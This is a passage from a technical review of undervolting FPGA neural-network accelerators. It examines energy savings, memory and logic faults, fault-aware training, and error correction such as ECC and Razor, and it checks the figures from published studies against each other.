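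Salami and colleagues nevertheless conclude that slowing the clock is not worthwhile for energy efficiency, based on a column headed "GOPs/J" in which V_min scores 1.00 and the 200 MHz setting only 0.75. A watt is one joule per second, so billions of operations per second per watt (GOPs/W) is the same as billions of operations per joule, and the study's GOPs/W and GOPs/J columns should match. Instead, every GOPs/J value is the GOPs/W value multiplied by the clock speed as a fraction of 333 MHz. For the slowest setting, that is 1.25 × 200/333 = 0.75.

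So "GOPs/J" penalizes a setting for the energy it uses and then again for being slow. Engineers often use combined measures like this, which are reasonable when both speed and economy matter, but this one doesn't measure energy alone. The slow setting uses 20% fewer joules per image than running at V_min.

Whether that helps a real machine depends on what else is switched on. If the machine can power everything down after each image, a slower accelerator keeps the other electronics on for longer. With the figures in the table, finishing quickly at V_min then uses less energy overall if those electronics draw more than about 2.3 W. If a camera delivers frames at a steady rate, the rest of the machine stays on anyway, so the slow clock saves energy as long as the accelerator finishes each image before the next one arrives.

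The delay itself can matter. If a network takes 20 milliseconds per image at 333 MHz, it takes nearly 29 at 200 MHz. A car at 108 km/h travels about 26 centimetres in the extra time. Unlike a wrong answer, this delay is known and constant, so an engineer can include it when calculating braking distance.

### Is the 43% too high?

Accepting errors may save even less than this. Between 570 and 540 mV, V² falls by only 10%, which should give about 11% more operations per joule. Lower static power can add to that gain, but 11% is far below 43%.

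The slow-clock measurements support the same conclusion. A 43% gain at unchanged speed means that the chip drew 70% of its V_min power at 540 mV and 333 MHz. At 545 mV and only 250 MHz, it drew 74%. Raising the clock speed by a third at almost the same voltage should increase power, not reduce it. One possible explanation is that corrupted data contain many zeros, so fewer wires switch.

A more mundane explanation is that the 43% is measured relative to the efficiency at nominal voltage. Salami and colleagues give the total gain as "more than 3X", which fits 2.6 plus 0.43 (3.03) better than 2.6 times 1.43 (3.7). If so, the last 30 mV add about 17% to the efficiency at V_min, less than the 25% gained with the slower clock, which is also the more accurate choice. However, Salami and colleagues compare the 43% directly with the 25%, which only makes sense if both are measured from V_min. We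 can't tell from the published numbers which reading is right, so the 14% is probably best treated as an upper limit on the efficiency that tolerating errors can add at this voltage.

In *Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing*, Rinkinen, Safarpour and colleagues (2025) undervolted a matrix multiplier on a ZC702, one of the older 28-nanometre boards. The multiplier helps a mobile-phone base station separate the signals of many users, which takes the same kind of arithmetic as a neural network. At its normal 100 MHz, the first detected error came at 0.807 V, down from a nominal 1.0 V. Power had by then dropped from 119 to 76 mW, a saving of 36%, which is almost exactly what V² predicts.

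Then they slowed the clock and looked for the first error again. Dividing power by clock speed gives the energy per clock cycle:

| Clock | First detected error | Crash voltage | Power at first error | Energy per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz | 0.807 V | 0.730 V | 76 mW | 0.76 nJ |
| 75 MHz | 0.765 V | 0.680 V | 59 mW | 0.79 nJ |
| 50 MHz | 0.695 V | 0.670 V | 32 mW | 0.64 nJ |
| 25 MHz | 0.633 V | 0.620 V | 18 mW | 0.72 nJ |

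Half speed is the most efficient of the four, with 19% more cycles per joule than full speed. Most of that advantage is gone at quarter speed, probably because each cycle takes twice as long as at half speed and the chip leaks current throughout. The alternative is to tolerate errors instead of slowing the clock. If power keeps following V², running at 100 MHz at the crash voltage would give about 22% more cycles per joule than stopping at the first error. The 75 MHz result is slightly worse than full speed for no obvious reason, which suggests that these measurements are uncertain by a few per cent, so 19% and 22% are effectively equal.

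Output quality drops sharply when the voltage is too low for the multiplier to work properly. With the test's simulated radio noise, the receiver got 4% of its bits wrong while the multiplier worked properly, but almost 70% wrong at 0.80 V, which is 7 mV below the voltage at which the first error was detected.

### Lowering only the memory voltage

Faults in stored weights did much less damage, at least on an easy task. Salami and colleagues ran a digit-reading network on four older boards. Without faults, it read 97.44% of the test digits correctly. At 0.54 V, its accuracy fell by 3.46 percentage points on the VC707, the worst board, and by 0.28 points on the best, one of the two KC705s. These losses are without error correction, which reduces them considerably.

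On the VC707, the 3.46-point drop in accuracy means about 346 more misread digits, which raises the error rate from 2.6% to 6.0%. That board had 334.7 faults per megabit, compared with 36.9 on the KC705. Accuracy began to fall once the voltage dropped below 0.59 V on the VC707 and below 0.56 V on the KC705.

In the version that Arslan presented, each weight takes up 16 bits, so the 1.49 million weights fill about 24 million bits. At the VC707's fault rate, roughly 8,000 of those bits are wrong, yet the network still reads 94 out of 100 digits correctly. Comparing this result with the ZCU102, where accuracy collapsed completely, is not a fair test of memory faults against logic faults, because the networks were different and recognising ten digits is far easier than sorting photographs into a thousand classes.

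The energy figure from this experiment needs more care than the accuracy figure. Salami and colleagues report that undervolting saved more than 90% of the power, but they mean the power of the BRAM. Arslan's presentation shows where the VC707's on-chip power went:

| BRAM voltage | BRAM power | Other on-chip power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 V (nominal) | 2.39 W | 6.47 W | 8.86 W |
| 0.61 V (lowest fault-free) | 0.25 W | 6.47 W | 6.72 W |
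| 0.54 V (crash voltage) | 0.15 W | 6.47 W | 6.62 W |

The saving for the whole chip is about a quarter, and nearly all of it is reached by 0.61 V, before the first fault. Lowering the voltage by another 70 mV cut BRAM power by 40%, but that is only 0.10 W, or about 1% of the chip's original power. All the errors occur in this last 70 mV, and the network lost three and a half points of accuracy. It is hard to think of an application where so small a saving would justify that loss.

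The saving almost disappears on newer chips. The ZCU102's BRAM uses under 0.1% of the on-chip power, or less than 13 mW, even though the accelerator occupied more than three-quarters of the blocks. Salami and colleagues attribute this to the newer BRAM design, which can cut power to unused parts of the memory. Undervolting the BRAM on such a board would put the stored data at risk to save a few milliwatts. The memory results still help explain how faults behave, but a designer should not expect the 90% saving on a current device.

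### A graph classifier checked bit by bit

Tahmasivand and colleagues made the most careful recent measurement on VeSGA, their classifier for small graphs, such as the network of atoms and bonds in a molecule. VeSGA represents each node as an 8,192-bit vector and combines neighbouring nodes by majority vote, so it has no weights and does no ordinary multiplication.

At 0.65 V, the results for all 7,538 test graphs were still correct to the last bit, and the dynamic energy per graph fell by half, slightly more than the 42% reduction expected if energy scales with V². The first faults must appear at a lower voltage, but the board's regulator could not go low enough to reach it.

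"Dynamic" power covers only what the board draws above its idle power, which is 4.05 W on the core rail and 12.7 W for the whole board. Dividing the published energy per graph by the time per graph shows that computing added only 1.2 to 2.2 W to the core rail. Halving that saves at most about 1 W on a board that draws some 15 W when busy. The total saving should be larger, because the lower voltage should also reduce the core rail's idle power, but it is still far less than half of the board's power.

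Raising the clock to 214 MHz at the same voltage cut the processing time per graph by 12%. The first bit errors appeared at this speed, but they did not change accuracy on any dataset the team tested.

The results at 230 MHz, where one dataset hung, depend on a generous definition of "tolerable". Tahmasivand and colleagues call a setting tolerable if accuracy stays within one standard deviation of its normal variation between test rounds. For MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, that standard deviation is 8.8 percentage points, so a drop from 85% to 77% would count as tolerable. Five of the six datasets passed at 230 MHz, but this result does not show "no loss of accuracy" in the sense of the ZCU102 experiment, or that the wrong bits were harmless.

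VeSGA also lets us compare undervolting with ordinary redesign. Rebuilding the accelerator with vectors of 512 digits instead of 8,192 changed accuracy by no more than 0.6 points and cut the dynamic energy per graph by up to a factor of eight, compared with a factor of two from undervolting. The two savings can be combined, but the redesign runs at the rated voltage and carries no risk of a hang, so it seems sensible to try it first.

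### Newer experiments, and transformers

Since 2020, researchers have published few new measurements of neural networks running on real boards at reduced voltage. Much of the recent work either measures another part of the FPGA or estimates the result without undervolting a chip.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues tested their voltage controller, described earlier, on the rail that powers a board's high-speed data links. At 10 gigabits a second, they saved up to 29.3% of that rail's power while allowing up to one bit in a million to be wrong, or up to 10,000 wrong bits every second. They did not test a neural network, so we don't know how those errors would affect one.

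Design software predicts much smaller savings than those measured on real boards. *Voltage Scaled Low Power DNN Accelerator Design on Reconfigurable Platform* (Paul, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) divides an array of multipliers into groups according to their slack and gives each group its own voltage, between 0.96 and 1.00 V. For a 28-nanometre Artix-7 chip, the manufacturer's software estimated that this would reduce dynamic power by 6% to 8%. The software doesn't support voltages below 0.95 V for that chip, so it can't estimate the large savings available at lower voltages. According to Salami and colleagues, most modern FPGAs also power all their logic from a single rail, so a designer can't give separate groups of multipliers their own voltages.

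Designs for purpose-built chips have more freedom. *GAVINA*, which lowers the voltage only for the less significant bits, improves energy efficiency on ResNet-18 by about 20% with negligible loss of accuracy. That figure comes from a model of the errors rather than from an undervolted board.

The largest gap in the evidence is for transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many newer vision systems. There seems to be no published measurement of one on an undervolted FPGA. The nearest evidence is *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026), which describes a way to prepare networks for the errors of a low-voltage accelerator. With at most 1% loss of accuracy, the method saves up to 38% of the energy for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 and up to 37% for OPT-125M, a small language model. The savings are 41% for ResNet-18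 and 43% for ResNet-50. The baseline is 0.7 V at 2 GHz. No FPGA logic runs anywhere near that fast, so the design is apparently meant for a purpose-built chip.

Most of the guardband found on the ZCU102 would probably remain for a transformer, since it depends more on the chip and the circuit than on the network. But transformers also need operations that simple image classifiers hardly use, such as scaling numbers by their average size in every layer. If an accelerator has extra circuits for these, one of them may contain the new critical path, so V_min has to be measured again. The behaviour below V_min is harder to predict. Even among five image classifiers on identical hardware, the loss of accuracy differed between networks. A language model that generates text also uses each word it produces to calculate the next, so a single wrong word can affect everything after it.

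## Why does a neural network absorb some faults and fail on others?

The digit-reading network still worked despite thousands of wrong bits in its weights because most of them changed a weight only slightly, or changed one that had little influence on the answer. A network fails when a fault turns a small number into a very large one, or when the right answer scored only slightly higher than the others before the fault.

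### How a wrong number loses its effect

A neuron adds up many products, so a wrong weight changes only one term of a long sum. If a fault changes a weight by Δ, the sum changes by Δ × x, where x is the input multiplied by that weight. The fault has no effect when x is zero, which happens often because the previous layer replaces negative values with zero. The neuron's function *f* can also remove an error. If the correct sum is −40 and the fault raises it to −10, *f* outputs zero in both cases.

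An error that gets past *f* affects accuracy only if it changes the network's decision. A classifier calculates a score for every class and picks the class with the highest one. Suppose a handwritten 7 scores 9.0 for "7" and 5.5 for "1". If faults change these scores to 8.2 and 7.1, the margin shrinks from 3.5 to 1.1, but the network still picks "7". This masking keeps accuracy unchanged just below the first-fault voltage.

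Masking is less dependable in the multipliers, where even a multiplication by zero can go wrong. In *STRIVE*, Gundi, Roy and Chakraborty (2025) simulated an accelerator in which each multiplier keeps one weight while the inputs stream past. If the weight is zero, the product stays at zero and no signal can arrive late. If only the input is zero, the multiplier has to switch from its previous product to zero, and a register that captures the result too early stores the wrong number. In seven of the eight networks they tested, more than 80% of the multiplications involved a zero. In six networks, more than a fifth of these multiplications by zero could fail this way.

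### Which bit is wrong

A weight of 5 is stored as the 8-bit integer 00000101. If the lowest bit flips, the weight becomes 4. If the first bit, called the sign bit, flips, the weight becomes −123, because that bit counts as −128. With an input of 20, the correct product is 100. The first fault changes it to 80, and the second changes it to −2,460. *Special Session* (2021) flipped bits in a network's 8-bit weights and found that flips in the sign bit reduced accuracy the most.

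On the Barcelona boards, failing memory cells read as 0, so a weight of 5 could become 4 or 1 but never −123. Small negative weights were at risk because a weight of −3, for example, could become 125.

Toca-Díaz, Gran Tejero and Valero (2024) show in *Shift-and-Safe* how much the position of a fault matters. They simulated six image classifiers that store each activation (the output of a neuron) in two bytes. They used the MoRS model to generate fault maps that extend the VC707 measurements below the board's crash voltage. They started from an existing design that reverses the order of the bits when only the upper byte has faults, which moves those faults to the lower byte. Reversal doesn't help if both bytes have faults. At 0.53 V, 6.6% of the activations had faults only in the lower byte after any reversal, and these reduced accuracy by about 1%. Faults in both bytes affected at most 0.24%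 of the activations but reduced accuracy by 34%.

The number format limits how large an error can be. One flip changes an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps, but flipping the top bit of a 32-bit floating-point number's exponent can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Terminal Brain Damage*, a 2019 study of deliberate attacks, found that about half of a network's parameters had at least one bit that reduced accuracy by more than 10% when flipped, because the parameter's value became enormous. Yet *Terminal Brain Damage* also cites earlier work in which random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters reduced accuracy by no more than 5%.

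*The Weight of a Bit* (2026) compared number formats by using electromagnetic pulses to disturb a memory chip that held the weights of four image classifiers. Accuracy fell sharply with floating-point weights. It fell less with 8-bit and 4-bit integers, especially in the larger networks. Results from floating-point networks therefore tend to overstate how much accuracy an FPGA accelerator with 8-bit weights would lose to faults.

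That protection does not extend to the sums. A sum of 1,000 products of 8-bit integers can't exceed about 16 million, but one wrong bit near the top of a 32-bit accumulator changes it by about a billion. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* reports that low-voltage errors in its simulated accelerator occur in those high-order bits.

### Are weights or activations more sensitive?

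In the Zaragoza group's earlier work, activations were more sensitive to faults than weights were. Toca-Díaz, Landeros Muñoz and colleagues (2022), in *Impact on the Accuracy of Aggressive Voltage Underscaling in CNN Accelerators*, simulated an accelerator with separate 2-megabyte memories for weights and activations, and applied fault maps from two real boards, a VC707 and a KC705. They ran two classifiers, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, with 16-bit fixed-point numbers. Faults in the weights removed at most a tenth of the original accuracy, while faults in the activations removed up to 60% on one network and 88% on the other.

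Accuracy became unacceptable at 0.58 V or 0.54 V, depending on the network. On the VC707 map, those voltages correspond to 90 and 13,204 faulty bits, respectively, out of nearly 17 million.

Toca-Díaz and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the numbers. SqueezeNet's weights are all fractions, so they need no integer bits, while its activations need six. A fault in the top integer bit changes an activation by 32, but the worst fault in a weight's fractional bits changes the weight by only 0.5. Size can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet uses four integer bits for both and its activations were still more sensitive. The point at which the error enters the calculation probably matters too. An error caused by a wrong weight still has to pass through *f* and any scaling step before it reaches the next layer, whereas a faulty activation memory corrupts the number after those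 steps.

Object detectors that use 32-bit floating-point numbers gave the opposite result. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) found in *Hardware faults that matter* that a flipped bit in a weight was about twice as likely to corrupt the detections as one in an activation. They also cite an earlier study of image classifiers in which activations were 50 times more resilient than weights. The number format probably explains much of the disagreement, because fixed-point formats give small weights a narrow range, while floating-point formats give every number the same very wide range.

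*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) gives the most relevant figures for an FPGA with 8-bit integers. Its classifier for small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) got about 5% of its answers wrong without faults. With 1% of the weight bits wrong, the error rate was 7%. With only 0.5% of the activation bits wrong, it was almost 22%, and with the same share of wrong bits in the input pictures, it was 23%. The training specifically protected the weights, which probably widened the gap. Still, the result agrees with Zaragoza's, and a designer who tests only faulty weights is likely to miss the more serious effects of faults in activations and inputs.

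### Early layers, large networks and hard tasks

Faults near the input usually do the most damage. *SPINE* (2026) flipped stored bits in small quantised networks and showed that flips in the first layers caused the most misclassifications. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) found the same tendency in networks of different depths. An early error passes through every later layer and can reach more neurons at each one.

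These results compare the harm per flipped bit, but a larger layer also has more flipped bits. In the digit-reading network, the first layer has 802,816 weights and the last has 1,280. At the same fault rate per bit, the first layer would contain more than 600 times as many flipped bits. Giving every layer the same protection is therefore inefficient. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) concludes that uniform protection gives some layers too much and others too little.

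A larger network has more redundancy, but a harder task can cancel out that advantage. The ZCU102 experiment could not separate the two effects. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) comes closer to separating them, using simulated bit flips in an accelerator's registers. Replacing a three-layer network with LeNet, a small convolutional network, made critical faults ten times less likely on the same handwritten digits. Training LeNet on CIFAR-10 pictures made them more than ten times as likely as on the digits. LeNet was 98.6% accurate on the digits but 70.8% on the pictures. A network that often gets answers wrong probably also gets many right by a narrow margin, so a small error can change them.

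Redundancy also explains why pruned networks are more sensitive to faults. Pruning removes some connections that would have helped to outweigh an error. The pruned VGGNet on the ZCU102 lost more accuracy than the full version, and *The Weight of a Bit* cites an earlier simulation in which sensitivity to faults rose with the amount of pruning.

### Why average accuracy is a poor measure of safety

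The digit-reading network made about 346 extra errors on the VC707 at the crash voltage. Its overall accuracy would be the same whether those errors were spread evenly across the ten digits or all fell on one. If they were spread evenly, each digit would account for about 35 of them. If they all fell on one digit, the network would misread about a third of that digit's roughly 1,000 test images.

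A classifier can have high overall accuracy while missing every example of a rare class. If pedestrians appear in 2% of a vehicle camera's test images, a classifier that misses all of them loses only two percentage points of accuracy. *Silent Blindness* (2026) injected faults into classifiers that detect malware by monitoring a processor's activity, and in one case a single flipped bit reduced the share of malware detected to 0%. If one program in a hundred is malware, a detector that never raises an alarm is still 99% accurate.

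Nobody seems to have published class-by-class accuracy measurements for an undervolted FPGA. The closest evidence comes from Qutub and colleagues, who flipped single bits in three object detectors. The usual measure for such networks, average precision, pools the detections from all images. For the detector Faster R-CNN on street scenes, flips in the activations changed average precision by less than 0.1%, but 0.7% of the images lost more than 30% of their correct detections. With one such flip per image and 30 images a second, a loss that large would occur about every five seconds.

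Average precision can exaggerate the damage as well. Flipping one weight bit per image cut the average precision of another detector, YOLOv3, from 89.4% to 34.4%. In an example from the same detector and dataset, only 3.2% of the images had corrupted detections. But those images contained dozens of false objects on average, and the average confidence of all detections in them rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1, so software that ignores uncertain detections would have kept the false objects. Qutub and colleagues also note that rare classes were particularly susceptible, which lowered the class-averaged score further.

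Persistent faults are harder to filter out. A tracking program can ignore an object that appears in only one frame, but a faulty memory cell affects every frame. Qutub and colleagues tested this by fixing single bits at 1 while YOLOv3 processed a 126-frame video. About 3% of such faults in the weights produced a false object that lasted for at least ten of 15 frames, or a third of a second.

These percentages don't carry over directly to undervolted BRAM. The harmful flips in the floating-point detectors changed an exponent bit from 0 to 1, while flips from 1 to 0 had no visible effect. The 1-to-0 flips seen in the Barcelona experiments might therefore do little harm to floating-point weights, although they can make a small negative 8-bit weight large and positive.

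An 8-bit network may become less confident when faults occur. In one network that Stutz and colleagues tested, errors in 1% of the weight bits lowered average confidence from 97% to 78%. Accuracy fell further, from 96% to 68%, so the network was overconfident by about ten percentage points.

*On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning* (2023) found that, even without faults, switching hardware types affected accuracy most for minority classes in its largest network. This suggests that rare classes have less margin to lose, though it is only an analogy for low-voltage faults. A useful test would report the worst class and the worst image alongside the average, but Taheri (2026), in *PhD Thesis Summary*, notes that neural networks have no commonly accepted reliability metric.

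### Training a network for one chip's faults

If the faults in a memory stay in the same places, a network can learn to work around them. MATIC, a method from the University of Washington, does this in three steps. Kim, Howe and colleagues (2017), in *MATIC*, describe them as follows:

1. Lower the memory's voltage to the intended level, write and read every address, and record which cells fail and whether they read as 0 or 1.
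2. Train the network with those bits forced to their faulty values. Training then adjusts the other weights to compensate, and keeps a more precise copy of each weight so that small adjustments can add up.
3. In operation, use eight cells per memory that are on the verge of failing as "canaries". A controller lowers the voltage until one of them fails, then raises it by one step and restores the canaries' contents.

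The team tested MATIC on a purpose-built 65-nanometre chip with 9 kilobytes of memory. The network had 100 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and it classified 90.6% of the test digits correctly at the rated 0.9 V. At 0.50 V, 28% of the memory cells failed. An ordinary network classified 29.3% of the digits correctly at that voltage, while one trained with MATIC classified 87% correctly.

Kim and colleagues report a 3.3-fold reduction in energy per clock cycle, but with the clock slowed from 250 to 17.8 MHz. At full speed the reduction was 1.4-fold. The 3.3-fold result also came from running the memory at 0.55 V, and at room temperature the first memory faults appeared only at 0.53 V. Most of the gain at room temperature therefore came from removing the guardband.

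In their table of results, lowering the memory voltage from 0.55 V to 0.50 V, with the logic voltage and clock unchanged, cut total energy by 3%, from 20.60 to 19.98 picojoules per cycle. At 0.50 V, 28% of the cells were faulty, and the network lost more than three points of accuracy.

### What happens when the faults change?

The main objection to such training is that faults differ from chip to chip. To test this objection, Stutz and colleagues trained a network with one fixed pattern of faults, in which 2.5% of the weight bits were wrong. They then measured the network's error rate with the same pattern, with a subset of those faults, and with random patterns.

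| Faults during the test | 1% of bits wrong | 2.5% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in training | 8.5% errors | 7.4% errors |
| Random patterns | 12.1% errors | 61.6% errors |

A network trained this way would be useless on most other chips. Each chip would need its own fault map and training run, and somebody would have to test each network separately. On an FPGA, even recompiling the design could cause errors, because the software might move the weights to memory blocks with different faults.

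In the top row of the table, the network made more errors when fewer bits were wrong. The effect was stronger without an extra limit on the size of the network's weights, with errors rising from 7.9% to 14.1%. Presumably the network had adjusted its healthy weights to cancel the faults, and these adjustments caused errors when the faults disappeared. Raising the voltage, the natural response to a sign of trouble, would make the answers worse here unless the system also loaded a different network.

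MATIC's canaries partly avoid this by keeping the fault pattern roughly constant and letting the voltage vary. In a climate chamber between −15 and 90 °C, the controller raised the memory voltage as the chip got colder. The readings were two to ten minutes apart, so the test shows how well the method follows slow temperature changes, but not what happens during a voltage dip shorter than a microsecond.

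### Training against random errors

Stutz and colleagues instead prepare a network for faults in any position, a method others have since applied to drones. They first change the number format, giving each layer its own scale factor, storing weights as unsigned integers, and rounding to the nearest value instead of always rounding down. With 0.5% of the weight bits wrong, the CIFAR-10 error rate was 11.3% with this format, compared with 24.8% for ordinary 8-bit weights that also had one scale factor per layer.

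The next step, weight clipping, limits how large any weight may become during training. To still reach high confidence, the network has to combine many moderate weights instead of relying on a few large ones, so one wrong weight matters less. Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training a clipped network to reach only 90% confidence in the right class, which reduced its need to use many weights. The error rate at 1% wrong bits rose from 13% to 29%.

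Finally, they add random errors during training. The program calculates an update using the correct weights, flips each stored bit with a small probability, and calculates a second update using the faulty weights. It then applies both updates to the correct weights. Each round uses new random flips, so the network can't adapt to any one pattern.

With 1% of bits wrong, the number format alone left an error rate of 32%. Adding a separate clipping limit for each layer lowered it to 7.0%, and training with random errors lowered it further to 6.4%. Most of the improvement came from clipping, which spread the decision over more weights before the network was trained with any errors.

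The method also worked with fault maps from two real memory chips. On one, the trained network had an error rate of 7.6% with about 2.75% of the bits wrong. On the other, it had a similar error rate, 7.3%, with only 1.08% of the bits wrong, because the faults lined up in columns and could hit the same important bit in many weights. Training on random faults therefore carries over to other chips much better than training on one pattern, but an unfavourable arrangement of faults still reduces accuracy.

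For an FPGA's weight memory, choosing a good number format may be enough. The VC707 stopped working when about 0.06% of its BRAM bits were wrong, far below the rates at which training with random bit errors helps most. With 0.05% of bits wrong, an ordinary 8-bit network with one scale factor per layer had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 4.4% without faults. With one scale factor for the whole network, the error rate was 86%. The margin is smaller on harder image sets such as TinyImageNet, where one wrong bit in 100,000 raised an ordinary 8-bit network's error rate by more than seven percentage points.

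Stutz and colleagues estimate that running memory below its lowest fault-free voltage with their method saves 20% to 30% of memory-access energy on CIFAR-10, while accuracy falls by less than 0.8 points with 8-bit weights and 2 points with 4-bit weights. The method would save almost no energy on a ZCU102, where BRAM uses hardly any power.

Training for weight faults did not help with faults in the input images. When 0.5% of the input bits were wrong, the error rate was about 22% with or without this training. Training for faults in weights, inputs and activations together reduced it to 13.8%, but doubled the error rate without faults from 4.6% to 9.2%, an increase that would apply even at the rated voltage.

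Late signals in the multipliers are harder to train for because they depend on the numbers passing through and often affect the highest bits. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors* accounts for them by training the network to keep its activations within a range that the low-voltage accumulators can handle. This requires knowing where a particular circuit fails, so the result may again depend on the chip and its temperature.

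### Protecting the bits that matter most

*GAVINA*, the simulated 12-nanometre design that lowers the voltage only for less important bits, multiplies numbers one pair of bits at a time. Two 4-bit numbers have 16 such pairs. The pair of lowest bits contributes at most 1 to the result, while the pair of highest bits contributes up to 64. GAVINA processes the more important pairs at 0.55 V and the others at 0.35 V. An optimisation program sets the cutoff between the two groups for each layer, and protects sensitive layers, such as the input layer, more.

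Using the lower voltage throughout nearly doubles energy efficiency but reduces accuracy. The 20% gain reported earlier comes from settings that protect enough bits to keep the accuracy loss negligible. Using fewer bits gives a much larger gain. At the safe voltage, changing from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers makes GAVINA about 3.5 times as efficient.

An ordinary FPGA can't change its voltage fast enough to use this design. GAVINA has to change the voltage within a small part of its 20-nanosecond clock cycle, and its designers assume a suitable regulator without building one. Ben Ahmed and colleagues' FPGA controller takes 2.3 milliseconds to change the voltage, which is as long as 115,000 of those cycles.

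A simpler version of the same idea protects weights in memory. Taheri describes a method that stores weights with fewer bits and uses the space saved for two extra copies of the most significant bit. When the accelerator reads a weight, it takes the majority value of the three copies. A 5-bit weight protected this way takes up seven bits, still less than an ordinary 8-bit weight.

### What training cannot reach

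All these training methods make a network better at handling wrong numbers, but they can't help if the accelerator stops producing numbers, because no choice of weights can replace a lost handshake signal. Tahmasivand and colleagues tested a graph classifier that hung this way. *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) cites fault-injection experiments in which the registers that control an accelerator were especially vulnerable.

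GAVINA keeps the control circuits out of the low-voltage region for this reason. It also has extra registers at the boundary, because a register that captures a changing signal can briefly stay between 0 and 1 and cause errors in the circuits it feeds. On the ZCU102, the VCCINT rail supplies both the multipliers and the control circuits, so the voltage can go no lower than the control circuits allow, however well the network tolerates wrong products.

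## Can faults be caught and corrected without losing the energy saving?

Most of the energy saving remains if the accelerator runs close to the voltage at which faults first appear. Checking every layer typically adds a few per cent to the running time, whereas removing the guardband on the ZCU102 cut the energy per image by 62%. At much lower voltages, nearly every image contains an error, and repeating the work uses more energy than the lower voltage saves. Error-correcting codes protect stored bits and checksums protect multiplication, but both can miss a fault in the control path.

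### Error-correcting memory

Xilinx builds an error-correcting code (ECC) into its BRAM. With the code switched on, four 18-bit rows form one word of 64 data bits and eight check bits. In the usual form of this code, seven of the check bits each record whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the accelerator reads the word, the memory recalculates these values and compares them with the stored ones. Every bit belongs to a different combination of groups, so the pattern of mismatches shows which bit is wrong, and the memory flips it back.

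The eighth check bit covers the whole word, so the memory can detect that two bits are wrong but can't identify which two. Three wrong bits can produce the same check result as one wrong bit, in which case the memory flips a correct bit and reports the error as corrected.

Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman tested the code on a VC707 at 0.54 V in *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories* (2019). The code corrected more than 90% of the faults and detected another 7%. The chip had 652 faults per megabit, so the remaining share of under 3% is up to about 20 faults per megabit. Across the chip's 32 megabits, as many as 640 wrong bits could reach the accelerator without warning. The number would be about half that for typical weights, because a failing cell does no harm if it should hold a 0.

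For the digit-reading network, the code removed most of the damage. At 0.54 V the network misread 6.15% of the digits without ECC and 3.12% with it, compared with 2.56% when the memory had no faults. In a test of 10,000 digits, that is 56 extra mistakes instead of 359. (The study's conclusion gives the remaining loss as 0.06%, apparently a misprint for 0.56 percentage points.)

The check bits take up a ninth of the memory, and in the test design the share of look-up tables in use rose from 3% to 12%. ECC also used 13 mW, which raised BRAM power at 0.54 V from 198 to 211 mW, or 6.6%. (The published figure of 4.2% is relative to the power at 0.61 V.) Lowering the voltage from 0.61 to 0.54 V saves 112 mW without ECC and 99 mW with it. ECC therefore preserves nearly nine-tenths of the saving, but the saving is only about 0.1 W on a chip that draws almost 7 W.

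ECC may be more useful as an alarm. Words with two bad bits usually appear before words with three, so Salami and colleagues suggest lowering the voltage until the memory reports its first double error. The alarm covers only words the accelerator reads, and it depends on the data in them. If a word has three failing cells and two of them should hold zeros, only one bit is wrong and ECC corrects it. Loading new weights that need ones in all three cells could cause a silent error at the same voltage.

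The code also can't detect when the accelerator reads the wrong word. If a late signal corrupts the address, the memory returns a different word with valid check bits.

This kind of code doesn't suit arithmetic either, because it can repair only single-bit errors. *Error Analysis for the Support of Robust Voltage Scaling* (2005) found that low-voltage faults in logic often change several output bits at once, in both directions, even when errors are rare. In the earlier example of 127 + 1, if a register captures 126 instead of 128, seven of the eight bits are wrong: six read 1 instead of 0, and one reads 0 instead of 1.

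### Keeping weights out of the weakest blocks

Since a small share of the blocks holds many of the faults, a designer can leave those blocks empty. Salami and colleagues mapped the faults on a VC707, then told the design software not to place any weights in the worst 1.8% of blocks, about 37 out of 2,060. They tested this alone and together with ECC:

| Protection | Accuracy loss at 0.54 V | Lowest voltage without loss |
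|---|---|---|
| None | 3.46 points | 0.59 V |
| Avoiding the worst blocks | 0.85 points | Not given |
| ECC | 0.57 points | 0.57 V |
| Both | 0.1 points | 0.56 V |

The two methods work well together because each handles faults that the other doesn't. Faults in the worst blocks are so dense that many words contain two or more, which ECC can't repair. Faults elsewhere are mostly isolated, so ECC repairs them easily.

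However, as with training a network for one chip's faults, a manufacturer would have to measure every unit it sells and compile a separate configuration file for each. The design must also leave some blocks empty. The digit-reading network already filled more than 90% of the blocks, and a design that needed all of them could not use this method. This is an elegant solution for a research board, but it's hard to see it working in a product that sells in the thousands.

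### Catching late signals at the register

The multipliers and other logic use most of the power. The classic method for catching and correcting their faults is Razor, which Ernst and colleagues introduced in 2003. It adds a "shadow" register, with a slightly delayed clock, next to the normal one. If the two registers hold different values, the signal arrived late, and the shadow register has the correct value. The circuit then pauses and either uses that value or repeats the step.

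Razor doesn't depend on what the circuit computes, so it can protect control signals as well as multipliers. But it covers only the registers that the designer pairs with a shadow register. It also fails if a signal is so late that it misses both clock edges, because both registers then hold the same wrong value.

Pausing becomes a problem in a large accelerator. *ThUnderVolt* (Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2018) considers an array of 256 × 256 multiply-and-add units, modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit. If each unit makes one timing error in 100,000 cycles, at least one of the 65,536 units makes an error in about half of all cycles. The units pass data to their neighbours in step, so when one pauses, they all must. In the paper's simulations, even an ideal version of Razor saved at most 20% of the energy. Ignoring the errors was no better, because the network lost a lot of accuracy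 when only one operation in a thousand went wrong.

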